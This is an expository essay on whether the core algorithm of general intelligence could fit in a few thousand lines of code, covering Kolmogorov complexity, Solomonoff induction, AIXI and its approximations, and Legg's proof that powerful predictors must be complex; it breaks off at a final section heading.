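# Could the core algorithm of general intelligence fit in a few thousand lines of code?

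## What is being claimed, and how to count the code

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level or above. People have it, and many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to build machines that have it too, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers in AI and neuroscience have long asked how much someone would have to write down to create such a machine. Some think general intelligence comes from a compact learning procedure, perhaps a few thousand lines of code, and that most of the brain's biological detail is incidental to it. Others, most famously the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, hold that intelligence is a large collection of specialised mechanisms plus a large amount of knowledge, with no short core.

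John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, said in a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that AGI would likely take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". One person could write that much code, but not a web browser or an operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and thought it likely that all of them already had clear forerunners buried in the published literature. He acknowledged that nobody could be certain of any of this, and gave a 55 to 60 per cent chance of "signs of life" by 2030, meaning a system about as capable as a toddler with a learning disability. Many engineers and teachers could then educate it. His line count therefore covers only the learning system before this education.

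The physicist Michael Nielsen discusses the question in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his 2015 textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He leans towards answering yes, but does not believe that anyone will ever find a really short program for it, "anywhere up to a thousand lines of code". He still recommends working as though one existed, because an optimist tries more things and so discovers more than a pessimist who may be nearer the truth. That is advice about how to do research and has no bearing on the program's length. His historical argument is more relevant. Before Newton, the planets, the comets, the tides and the flight of a cannonball looked like separate subjects, but one short law explained them all. A complicated appearance is therefore poor evidence of a complicated cause. It is not evidence of a simple cause either, and the examples suffer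 from selection bias, because textbook writers celebrate unifications more than they do subjects like the chemistry of the cell, which looked complicated and remained so.

Carmack and Nielsen disagree less than they seem to. A working program of 5,000 or 30,000 lines would support Nielsen's doubt that a thousand lines would be enough, and it would also be largely consistent with Carmack's claim.

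The idea is much older than either of them. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, guessed that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing was then producing about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people could write the whole thing in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. The billion digits are his estimate for the adult mind, and his proposal relies on teaching to supply nearly all of them. He gave no figure for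 the child machine, and allowed that opinions would differ on how much to build into it, from the simplest thing that might work to a complete system of logical inference.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of the long short-term memory network, a neural network for handling sequences such as speech, has given the smallest numbers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he described certain theoretically optimal problem solvers as "just a few lines of code" and said that the most successful recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back into themselves) fit in five lines of pseudocode. Neither remark is an estimate for AGI, though people sometimes repeat them as if they were. He says the optimal solvers have too much overhead to be practical, and the five lines describe a type of network trained for tasks such as speech recognition. He expects the last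 step to AGI to be simple, but he didn't say how many lines it would take.

### Five things that can each be large or small

Five lines, thirty thousand lines and a billion digits measure different things. Carmack's forecast already separates several of the things involved, since the insights work "in concert with GPUs at scale" (GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic) and with data that everyone has access to, and the education comes afterwards. The table completes the separation for a person and for a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and act.

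| | In a large language model | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Core algorithm: the learning and decision procedure from which general abilities grow | The code that lays out the network and adjusts it during training | Whatever procedure for learning and deciding the genome lays down |
| Learned content | The weights, the adjustable numbers in the network | The synapses as experience has left them |
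| Training data | Text, images, recorded or simulated tasks | What a person sees, hears, does and hears from others |
| Computing power | Arithmetic on many thousands of chips | Years of activity in billions of neurons |
| Software and hardware underneath | Numerical libraries, compilers, operating system, chips | The chemistry that keeps neurons alive and firing |

The claim about a few thousand lines concerns only the top row. Any of the other four can be enormous without affecting the claim. They also vary fairly independently of one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, so its outside data was little more than the rules, and it made up for this by using a vast amount of computing to play against itself.

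François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles as a kind of IQ test for machines, draws a firm line between the first two rows. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that a system which stores more and more ready-made solutions gains skill but not intelligence, because intelligence is the capacity to master a new task quickly from little data. On his account, many insects get by very well on behaviour that evolution wrote into their genes and learn almost nothing, while people start with very little knowledge and a great capacity to acquire it. Chollet also conceded that working out a new solution takes building blocks, so memory and knowledge matter enormously to reasoning. Nobody on the compact side thinks a short program would be clever when first run.

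The line between core algorithm and learned content is unclear in one case. Patel brought up a demonstration in which Google researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. The model could then translate the language, though its training data had not included it. Its weights did not change. It learned the language using a procedure that training had already put into the weights. By the table's definition, that procedure is learned content, and the core algorithm is the shorter code that produced it. Someone who considers the procedure the real learner will arrive at a far larger count, and a fair amount of disagreement about how simple these systems are comes from this choice.

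Training data can also hide code that a line count should include. If the data contained the complete source code of a generally intelligent program, the core algorithm could be a single instruction to run it. To rule this out, the data must be of a kind that exists anyway, such as the books in a library or a child's experiences, and nobody who already has the algorithm may prepare them. Carmack raised a milder version of this concern about Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that played all the Atari games with one network. He pointed out that Gato had learned from the play of other systems, each trained on a reward function that somebody wrote by hand for that one game. A line count of Gato's own training code would not include that work.

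### From lines to bits

Lines are a poor unit. Programmers differ in how much they put on a line, and the same procedure takes many more lines in a low-level language than in Python. The standard remedy is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. The shortest possible description has a name of its own: the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, if U is the language and |p| the length of a program p,

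K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can shrink by more than k bits. With k at 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Short descriptions are therefore rare, and exist only when the object has structure. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives Newton's law of gravity as an example. Written as a short piece of code, the law greatly reduces the number of bits needed to record how apples and other objects fall, though it doesn't explain the quantum fluctuations of the apple's atoms.

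K_U(x) depends on the programming language U, which looks like a weakness. The usual defence is that changing the language changes K_U(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Let V be another language. A single interpreter, written in U, can read and run every program in V. Putting that interpreter in front of a V program gives a U program that is longer by the interpreter's length, c. Hence K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x. The same argument with U and V swapped bounds the difference in the other direction.

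The constant hardly matters for very large objects, but a core algorithm of a few thousand lines is small, so the defence is weaker here than textbooks suggest. The standard Python interpreter runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of C, so the constant between C and Python could exceed the entire length in dispute. Anyone could also invent a language with a one-letter instruction meaning "be generally intelligent", which would make the answer one letter. The claim therefore has content only if the language is general-purpose and somebody chose it before looking at the problem. Meeting these conditions adds little to the count, because a bare-bones interpreter for the language Lisp takes a few hundred lines.

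Libraries raise the same difficulty. Earlier in his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack remarked that people now import a few Python packages and do in a handful of lines what nobody could do ten years before. The packages do nearly all of the computation. A calculation written as plain Python loops can run thousands of times slower than on a GPU, perhaps a million times slower, so programmers use a C++ library for it. Schmidhuber readily agreed that his five lines rest on matrix multiplication, calculus and other abstractions that people built up over a very long time.

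A fair count includes every operation the algorithm calls on, at the length it would have if written as simply as possible. It leaves out code that only adds speed, which belongs under computing power. PyTorch, the library in which many researchers write their neural networks, contains more than a million lines, enough to rule out the compact view if they all counted. But most of that code exists to make arithmetic fast on many kinds of chip, to support features that a given program doesn't use, and to catch users' errors. The part a learner needs in principle is small, as shown by a 200-line program in plain Python that trains a small GPT-style language model.

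A program of 5,000 lines, with 40 characters per line and one byte per character, takes up 200,000 bytes, or 200 KB. Source code is repetitive, so an ordinary compression program might shrink it to a quarter of that size, which is 50 KB, or 400,000 bits. A single phone photo takes up dozens of times as much. The compressed program works out to 80 bits per line, and the other figures can be converted to bits at the same rate.

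| Lines of code | As plain text | Compressed to a quarter | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (too short, in Nielsen's view) | 40 KB | 10 KB | 80,000 |
| 5,000 | 200 KB | 50 KB | 400,000 |
| 30,000 (within Carmack's range) | 1.2 MB | 300 KB | 2.4 million |
| 1 million | 40 MB | 10 MB | 80 million |
| 12.5 million (equal to Turing's storage for an adult mind) | 500 MB | 125 MB | 1 billion |

The compression factor is a guess, but using a third or a fifth instead would change the figures by much less than the gaps between the rows. "Short" can reasonably mean anything from a few hundred thousand bits (the second row) to a few million (the third).

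Description length also gives a clean way to relate the core algorithm to what it learns. Let A be the core algorithm, D the training data, s the random numbers that training uses and W the finished weights. Running A on D and s produces W, so a description of the first three is a description of the fourth:

K(W) ≤ |A| + K(D) + |s| + c.

A network of 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, four million times the 400,000 bits of the worked example. A program that short can produce weights that large because whatever the weights contain beyond the program comes from the data or the random numbers, or is redundant. The compact view is about |A|, so the large size of modern models, which is the size of W, doesn't contradict it.

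Any working program sets an upper limit on the shortest possible length, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one wouldn't work. A 5,000-line program that learned to do whatever people do would therefore settle the question, while even a very long failure to write one would be much weaker evidence that it can't be done.

### Four theses

People who say that the core of intelligence is short may mean any of four things:

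1. A short program suffices for general intelligence, given unlimited computing power.
2. A short program suffices with amounts of data and computing power that people can actually supply.
3. The brain's own core algorithm is short.
4. People or AI systems can find a short program of this kind soon.

Thesis 2 implies thesis 1, because a program that works on a real computer also works on an unlimited one. Thesis 4 implies thesis 2 if people can run the program they find. Thesis 3 very nearly implies thesis 2, since a brain needs only one lifetime of data and about as much power as a dim light bulb. The implication would fail only if computers could not imitate the brain's operations with a practical amount of computing resources. None of the reverse implications holds, and a good deal of confusion comes from assuming that they do.

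Chess shows the difference between theses 1 and 2. A program that plays perfectly fits on a page or two. It tries every legal continuation to the end of the game, then picks a move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent, but no computer will ever finish the calculation. For decades, the programs that beat grandmasters also needed a large body of hand-written chess knowledge, and later ones used learning. Schmidhuber's few-line problem solvers are like the perfect chess program in that they support thesis 1 but are not evidence for or against thesis 2.

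Carmack holds thesis 2 without depending on thesis 3. He thinks that AI need not work the way the brain does, but that it would be foolish to ignore the brain, because it is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. On this view, even if neuroscientists discovered that the brain is a collection of evolutionary patches, a short artificial learner might still match it. Nielsen does not separate the two theses. In a side note he equates asking whether there is a simple algorithm for intelligence with asking whether a simple algorithm could think along essentially the same lines as the human brain, and he then looks for the answer in brains and genomes. His evidence therefore bears on thesis 3. If it counted against simplicity, thesis 2 would lose one source of support but could still rest on others.

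Thesis 4 is Carmack's boldest, and it has the least to do with length. Nielsen ends with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who sat silently while enthusiasts and sceptics of AI argued in the 1980s. When asked for his opinion, Schwartz said that some of these developments might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen agrees that many powerful and simple ideas are still missing. Even a hundred such ideas could fit in a short program. If each took 50 lines of code, the total would be 5,000 lines.

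## Short general learners that need unlimited computing power

A perfect chess program is short because the rules of chess define the problem completely. Unlimited computing power would not make driving a car or surviving in the wild as easy, because such tasks are hard even to define, as Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Thesis 1, that a short program suffices given unlimited computing power, therefore depends on a short rule for learning about a world that nobody has described in advance. Ray Solomonoff published such a rule for prediction in 1964, and Hutter extended it to action in 2000.

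### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's method, known as Solomonoff induction, takes a string of bits x and gives a probability for the next bit.

1. Choose a general-purpose programming language U and consider every program that anyone could write in it.
2. Run them all, and keep those whose output begins with x.
3. Give each surviving program p the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. One extra bit of length halves the weight.
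4. Predict with the weighted mixture. The probability of a 1 is the share of the weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 next.

In symbols, with b for the next bit,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is also the probability of generating p by tossing a fair coin for each bit. M(x) is therefore the probability that a program generated this way prints output that begins with x.

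A toy language shows how this works. Each program describes a pattern, which the computer repeats forever. The program first gives the pattern's length n, written as n−1 ones followed by a zero, and then the n bits of the pattern. "Repeat 01" is written 1001, which has four bits and so a weight of 1/16. "Repeat 0" is written 00, with a weight of 1/4. Suppose the data are 010101.

| Seen so far | Next bit | Probability the mixture gave it |
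|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 010 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0101 | 0 | 35/36 |
| 01010 | 1 | 137/140 |

After the first 0, the shortest surviving program is "repeat 0", so the mixture gives another 0 the higher probability. The second bit is 1, which eliminates "repeat 0". After 0101, "repeat 01" has a weight of 16/256 and "repeat 0101" has 1/256. All the longer patterns that begin with 0101 together have another 1/256, half of it on patterns that continue with a 0. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 17.5/18, or 35/36.

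Solomonoff proved that the total error stays below a fixed limit. Let μ be the true source of the data, K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program for it), and x_<t the bits before step t. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the result in this form:

Σ_t E[ Σ_b (M(b | x_<t) − μ(b | x_<t))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The sum on the left has infinitely many terms but can't exceed the fixed number on the right, so the errors must shrink towards zero. In the toy example they add up to about 1.9, which is below the upper bound of 4 × 0.693, or about 2.8.

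When the source involves no chance, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the shortest program that generates the data has N bits. It starts with a weight of 2^(−N) and keeps it, because it never contradicts the data. Each time the mixture predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the total weight disappears. The total starts at no more than 1, so the mixture can make at most N errors. If a program of 5,000 lines, or 400,000 bits, generated an endless high-definition film, the mixture would get at most 400,000 bits wrong, which is less than one per cent of the bits in a single uncompressed frame. The only assumption is that some program generates the data, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reasonably calls very weak. But the argument limits only the total number of errors, so they could come late.

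### From prediction to action

Hutter's agent, AIXI, uses the same weights to choose actions. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

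It is easiest to read from the right.

- Each q is a program for a possible world. It takes the actions a_1 to a_m as input and returns observations o and rewards r. The last sum adds up the weights of all the worlds that fit everything so far and also produce one particular future.
- The bracket is the total reward in that future, from the present step k to the final step m.
- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the world might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent sees each response before it acts again.
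- The argmax gives the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, records the response and starts again from step k+1.

The equation needs no separate rule for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an action that rules out some of the possible worlds raises the reward AIXI can expect later, so exploring has value as long as it is likely to lead to more reward. Logic isn't built in either. Hutter expects reasoning, creativity and most other aspects of intelligence to emerge from the pursuit of reward, though he says most of these claims still need proof.

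AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights, almost by definition, since its equation maximises that quantity. Guarantees for individual worlds are weaker. Hutter showed that no agent can do as well in every world as one that knew beforehand which world it was in. For example, if a world has two identical doors and one leads to permanent misery, an agent that doesn't know which one can only guess.

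All these results measure how much experience a learner needs and ignore computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher that is secure because large numbers are hard to factor. Given the public key, AIXI has almost nothing to learn, because a very short program can factor the key and decode the message. The theory ignores the program's running time, which might be longer than the age of the universe.

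### What it would cost to run them

No computer can carry out step 2 of Solomonoff's method. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether such a program will ever print another bit. A computer could run all programs side by side and add each one's weight when its output matches. The total would rise towards M(x), but nobody could tell how close it was. AIXI has the same problem because it contains the same sum.

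Strictly, neither of them is the short program that thesis 1 requires, because a program has to produce an answer eventually. The thesis has to rely on related methods that are computable, and Shane Legg proved a limit on how simple a powerful one can be. The most direct of these methods considers only programs up to a chosen length and stops each one after a chosen number of steps. As the length and number of steps increase, its predictions approach Solomonoff's.

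Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, applies the same idea to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs every program in parallel and gives each program of length ℓ a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. If such a program solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds after about 2^ℓ · t steps. The search is therefore slower than any other method by at most a constant factor, but that factor, 2^ℓ, grows exponentially with the length of the other method's program.

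For a program of length ℓ = 1,000 bits, or about a dozen lines, 2^ℓ is roughly 10^301. A computer that did 10^18 steps a second from the Big Bang until now would have done about 4 × 10^35 steps. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had been such a computer, their combined total would still fall short by a factor of more than 10^185. In three years, one of these computers could search programs of up to about 76 bits, less than a line of code, if each program ran for a thousand steps.

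AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It competes with every program of length at most l that uses at most time t per decision. First it checks every string of a chosen length l_P as a possible mathematical proof. It keeps each program for which it finds a valid proof that the program never overestimates its own future reward. Then, at every step, it runs all the programs it kept. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could be selected every time by reporting an enormous estimate.

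The preparation takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each decision takes time of order 2^l · t. The preparation takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Raising the limits changes only the numbers l, t and l_P in AIXItl's code, so its length grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P. With l at 400,000 bits, t at 10^18 steps and l_P at ten million bits, writing down all three takes about a hundred bits. The rest of the code is fixed and consists mainly of an interpreter and a proof checker, and small versions of both fit in a few hundred lines.

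AIXItl is therefore the best support for thesis 1. If any program within the limits acts as intelligently as a person, and a short enough proof backs its estimates, then AIXItl does at least as well by that measure. The proof condition leaves a gap, since there may be good programs whose quality nobody can prove. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 report that introduced AIXI, also described an earlier design with a worse gap. That agent averaged over time-limited models of the world, and its guarantee compared it only with agents that plan by brute force. A brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly, so the guarantee would be worthless even without the factor 2^l.

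### A version that ran, and what came of it

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; published in a journal in 2011) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI built for practical use. It replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts, planning and learning. To plan, the agent samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, as Go programs of the time did, and looks 2 to 12 steps ahead. To learn, it uses a mixture over small decision trees instead of a mixture over all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and larger trees get exponentially less weight, which keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity.

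*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes context tree weighting, the method for mixing the trees. At every node, the method gives half of the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. Applying this rule from the bottom of the tree upwards gives the exact weighted sum over every possible tree. At a depth of 5, there are 458,330 trees. At a depth of 32, the smallest that Veness and colleagues used, the number of trees has hundreds of millions of digits, but each new bit requires updating only 33 nodes.

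Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In eight of them, including mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and a poker game with three cards, it came close to the best possible play. It needed between 2,500 steps of experience (for one of the mazes) and 5 million (for the poker), and up to 12.6 seconds of computing per decision on an eight-core workstation. The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

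Hutter hoped in 2012 that a variant of the agent might learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned 49 of them with one algorithm, but it used a neural network instead of context trees. Joel Veness and David Silver, who had worked on MC-AIXI-CTW, helped build DQN. Theorists still work on AIXI itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, extends it to goals other than reward. But Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, write in their 2026 report that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive" and that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

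A network that learns to predict data from many sources behaves like a weighted mixture over those sources, provided it is large enough and training succeeds. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this by generating random programs, running them, and training networks to predict the output. Larger networks predicted better, and what the large ones learned carried over to other tasks. On simpler data, for which an exact optimal predictor exists, the largest networks matched it. The program generator and the training code are both short, so a compact procedure can produce a fairly general predictor on real hardware, though one far below human ability.

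Approximating the ideal predictor weakens the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026) showed in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor whose average total loss is within η bits of the ideal can have an error of order K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)) on a particular source μ, where K(μ) is the source's complexity in bits. If η is a millionth of a bit and the complexity is 100 bits, the second term is about 10^24. They constructed such a case by taking an ideal predictor and replacing its forecasts with coin tosses after one rare opening sequence. This hardly changes the average loss, but it ruins the predictions for a source that always begins with that sequence. Averaged over all sources by weight, the extra error is only of order η, so a trained network could be close to ideal on average and still fail badly on particular complicated sources.

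### Two objections to a universal learner

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out general learners. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the theorem for learners that classify things. If every possible way of assigning the labels is equally likely, every algorithm has the same expected error rate on new cases. With two labels, that rate is one half however many examples the algorithm has seen, because for every assignment that fits the examples and gives a new case one label, another fits them equally well and gives it the other label.

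Lattimore and Hutter answer that treating all assignments as equally likely is a strong assumption. Under that assumption, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of recorded blue skies. Almost all long strings are incompressible, so an average over all possible problems is mostly an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn. Solomonoff's weights favour structured problems without preferring any one kind of structure. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under these weights, some algorithm does better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny, and they doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training examples.

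However strong their proof is, the reply still answers the objection, because the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and people learn a great deal. Whatever structure in the world lets people learn is available to machines too. The theorem does establish that every successful learner has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favour some patterns over others. A preference for short programs is one such bias and takes very little code, but it may not be enough to learn quickly from the amount of data a child gets.

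A second objection is that the weights depend on the choice of programming language. For prediction, changing the language raises the limit on wrong guesses by at most the length of an interpreter. A minimal interpreter of 300 lines is about 24,000 bits, which is small next to a lifetime of data. But *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) concedes that predictions can be arbitrary while the data are shorter than a typical compiler. Hutter proposes supplying background knowledge as the first part of the data, which reduces the error limit to the complexity that remains once that knowledge is given. He admits, however, that this blurs the boundary between building an agent and training it.

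The objection is more serious for agents than for predictors. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the effect of a bad choice of language eventually fades. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does. If the shortest programs in some language describe worlds where doing anything but sitting still brings permanent punishment, AIXI would sit still and never collect the evidence that those programs are wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports the general result that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its weights are badly chosen, although researchers had once conjectured that it always would. A short universal agent therefore needs a sensible language as well as a short equation. An ordinary language such as Lisp is probably sensible enough, though nobody has proved it.

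### From an infeasible program to a feasible one

Solomonoff's formula, AIXI and AIXItl show that generality by itself takes very little code, which refutes the common argument that intelligence must be complicated because it copes with so many different things. Hutter drew this conclusion in 2003, but in the same passage he agreed with his opponents about practice, writing that builders should supply special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them, to keep the computing manageable. He also worried that evolution may have used its enormous computing power to store in the genes information that no short program could work out in a reasonable time.

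Levin search shows how adding code could make learning faster. Each correct bit of the target program supplied in advance halves the remaining search. A fast machine can manage a search of 76 bits, so for a 400,000-bit target, someone would have to supply the other 399,924, which amounts to writing the program by hand. If blind search were the only way to learn, thesis 1 would be true, but thesis 2, which requires a short program that people can run, would be hopeless.

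Context tree weighting computes an exact sum over more trees than anyone could list, using a rule that fits on one line. It can do this because the trees share most of their parts, so one calculation serves a huge number of them. Its trees are much too simple for general intelligence, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the space of all programs. But it shows that the exponential amount of computation can come from the method of calculation, and that avoiding it doesn't always take more code. It remains an open mathematical question whether a similar shortcut exists for a class of models rich enough to describe the real world.

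## The proof that powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can both run on a computer and learn nearly as much. Any program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself, so very powerful predictors are "necessarily highly complex". Legg argued that the same is true of agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards.

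This seems to refute the compact view. It even seems to count against thesis 1, that a short program suffices given unlimited computing power, because Legg gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

### A sequence that always does the opposite

Legg's definitions are generous to the predictor:

- A computable predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always finishes, and outputs one bit as its guess of what comes next.
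- A predictor p can learn to predict an infinite sequence ω if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. It may make a trillion mistakes first, and nobody needs to know which one was the last.
- The complexity of a sequence ω is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(ω). Legg leaves out sequences that no program prints.

By these definitions, simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is eventually all zeros, even if its first billion bits come from coin tosses. A slightly longer program learns every sequence that repeats a block of bits, however long and irregular the block is.

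But for every predictor there is also a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. To build it, run the predictor on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess. Then run it on that one bit, write down the opposite again, and continue forever. In symbols,

x_(k+1) = 1 − p(x_1 … x_k).

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

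| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence that defeats it is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. A sequence built this way to defeat a predictor is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program can print it using the predictor's own code plus a loop that runs the predictor, flips its answer and adds the result to the string. Hence K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the length of the loop. In Python the loop takes about five lines, or 400 bits at 80 bits per line.

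Guessing with probabilities doesn't help much. The loop can always output the bit to which the predictor gives a lower probability, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a more complicated version of this construction to argue against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces Putnam's argument to the claim that no method can both be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. Legg's version also keeps track of the number of bits.

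### How many bits a powerful predictor needs

The theorem now takes three steps. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn the sequence ω that does the opposite of its guesses, so K(ω) must be greater than n. But K(ω) is at most K(p) + c, so

K(p) > n − c.

Legg also showed that this limit is almost exact, by describing a predictor that barely exceeds it. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. The predictor has the value of h written into its code and works as follows:

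1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel.
2. After seeing k bits of the sequence, wait until h of the programs have each printed k+1 bits.
3. Keep the ones whose first k bits match the sequence. If several remain, take the first in alphabetical order, and guess the next bit it printed.

A program that stops printing produces only finitely many bits, so once k is large enough, the only programs that reach k+1 bits are the h programs that print forever. One of them prints the sequence in question. Turing's result means that without h, the predictor could not tell when to stop waiting.

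Since h is less than 2^(n+1), it can be written in little more than n bits, and the whole predictor is at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n+1) + c′ bits long, where c′ is the length of the fixed code. For n = 400,000, that is about 400,038 bits plus the fixed code. Nearly all of this length is taken up by a single number, the count of programs that run forever. The predictor contains no knowledge of the world and no specialised mechanisms of the kind Minsky had in mind.

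Legg's predictors already have unlimited data, so people who favour a compact core can't rely here on their common reply that a short program can learn whatever it lacks. He also proved that for every n there is one sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. Each term is the opposite of the guess made by whichever of these short predictors has made the fewest mistakes so far. The current leader is wrong every time, so the number of mistakes grows without limit for all of them. A short predictor in this case lacks information about which programs always finish, and it can't get that information by watching the sequence.

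### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg's second result is about finding these predictors. Suppose a formal system of mathematics, such as standard set theory, proves only true statements about predictors. Then there is a threshold m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though infinitely many programs do.

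The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a program goes through every possible proof in the system until it finds a proof of a statement of the form "p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n", and then prints p. This program consists of a proof checker, whose length is fixed, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of p. But p must have a complexity of about n, so for large n the search cannot succeed.

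Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and language. It would be higher in an everyday programming language, because a 300-line proof checker alone is 24,000 bits, but that is still far below 400,000. Anyone can prove that the predictor with h written into it works if h is correct. The difficulty is that, for large n, nobody can prove that a particular value of h is correct.

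Legg concluded that people cannot discover very powerful predictors through mathematics, and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. This is a weak objection to thesis 4, that people or AI systems can find a short program soon. Engineers seldom prove that a learning program is general before they use it, and human intelligence evolved without any such proof.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares these negative results with the guarantees for Bayesian learners, which weight a list of hypotheses much as Solomonoff induction weights programs. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of w = 2^(−20), a learner that predicts with the weighted mixture has a total expected error of at most ln(1/w), or about 14. For a learner that uses only its best hypothesis at each step, the limit is 21/w, or about 22 million.

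Both guarantees require the truth to be on the learner's list, and no learner that a computer can run lists every computable truth. Legg and colleagues therefore saw "no hope" for an implementable general learning algorithm "powerful enough to learn any computable data". They added that counting computing time or memory as part of complexity would not change the result. Flipping a bit takes almost no time or memory, so a fast predictor's opposite sequence is nearly as fast to compute.

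### What general intelligence needs from a predictor

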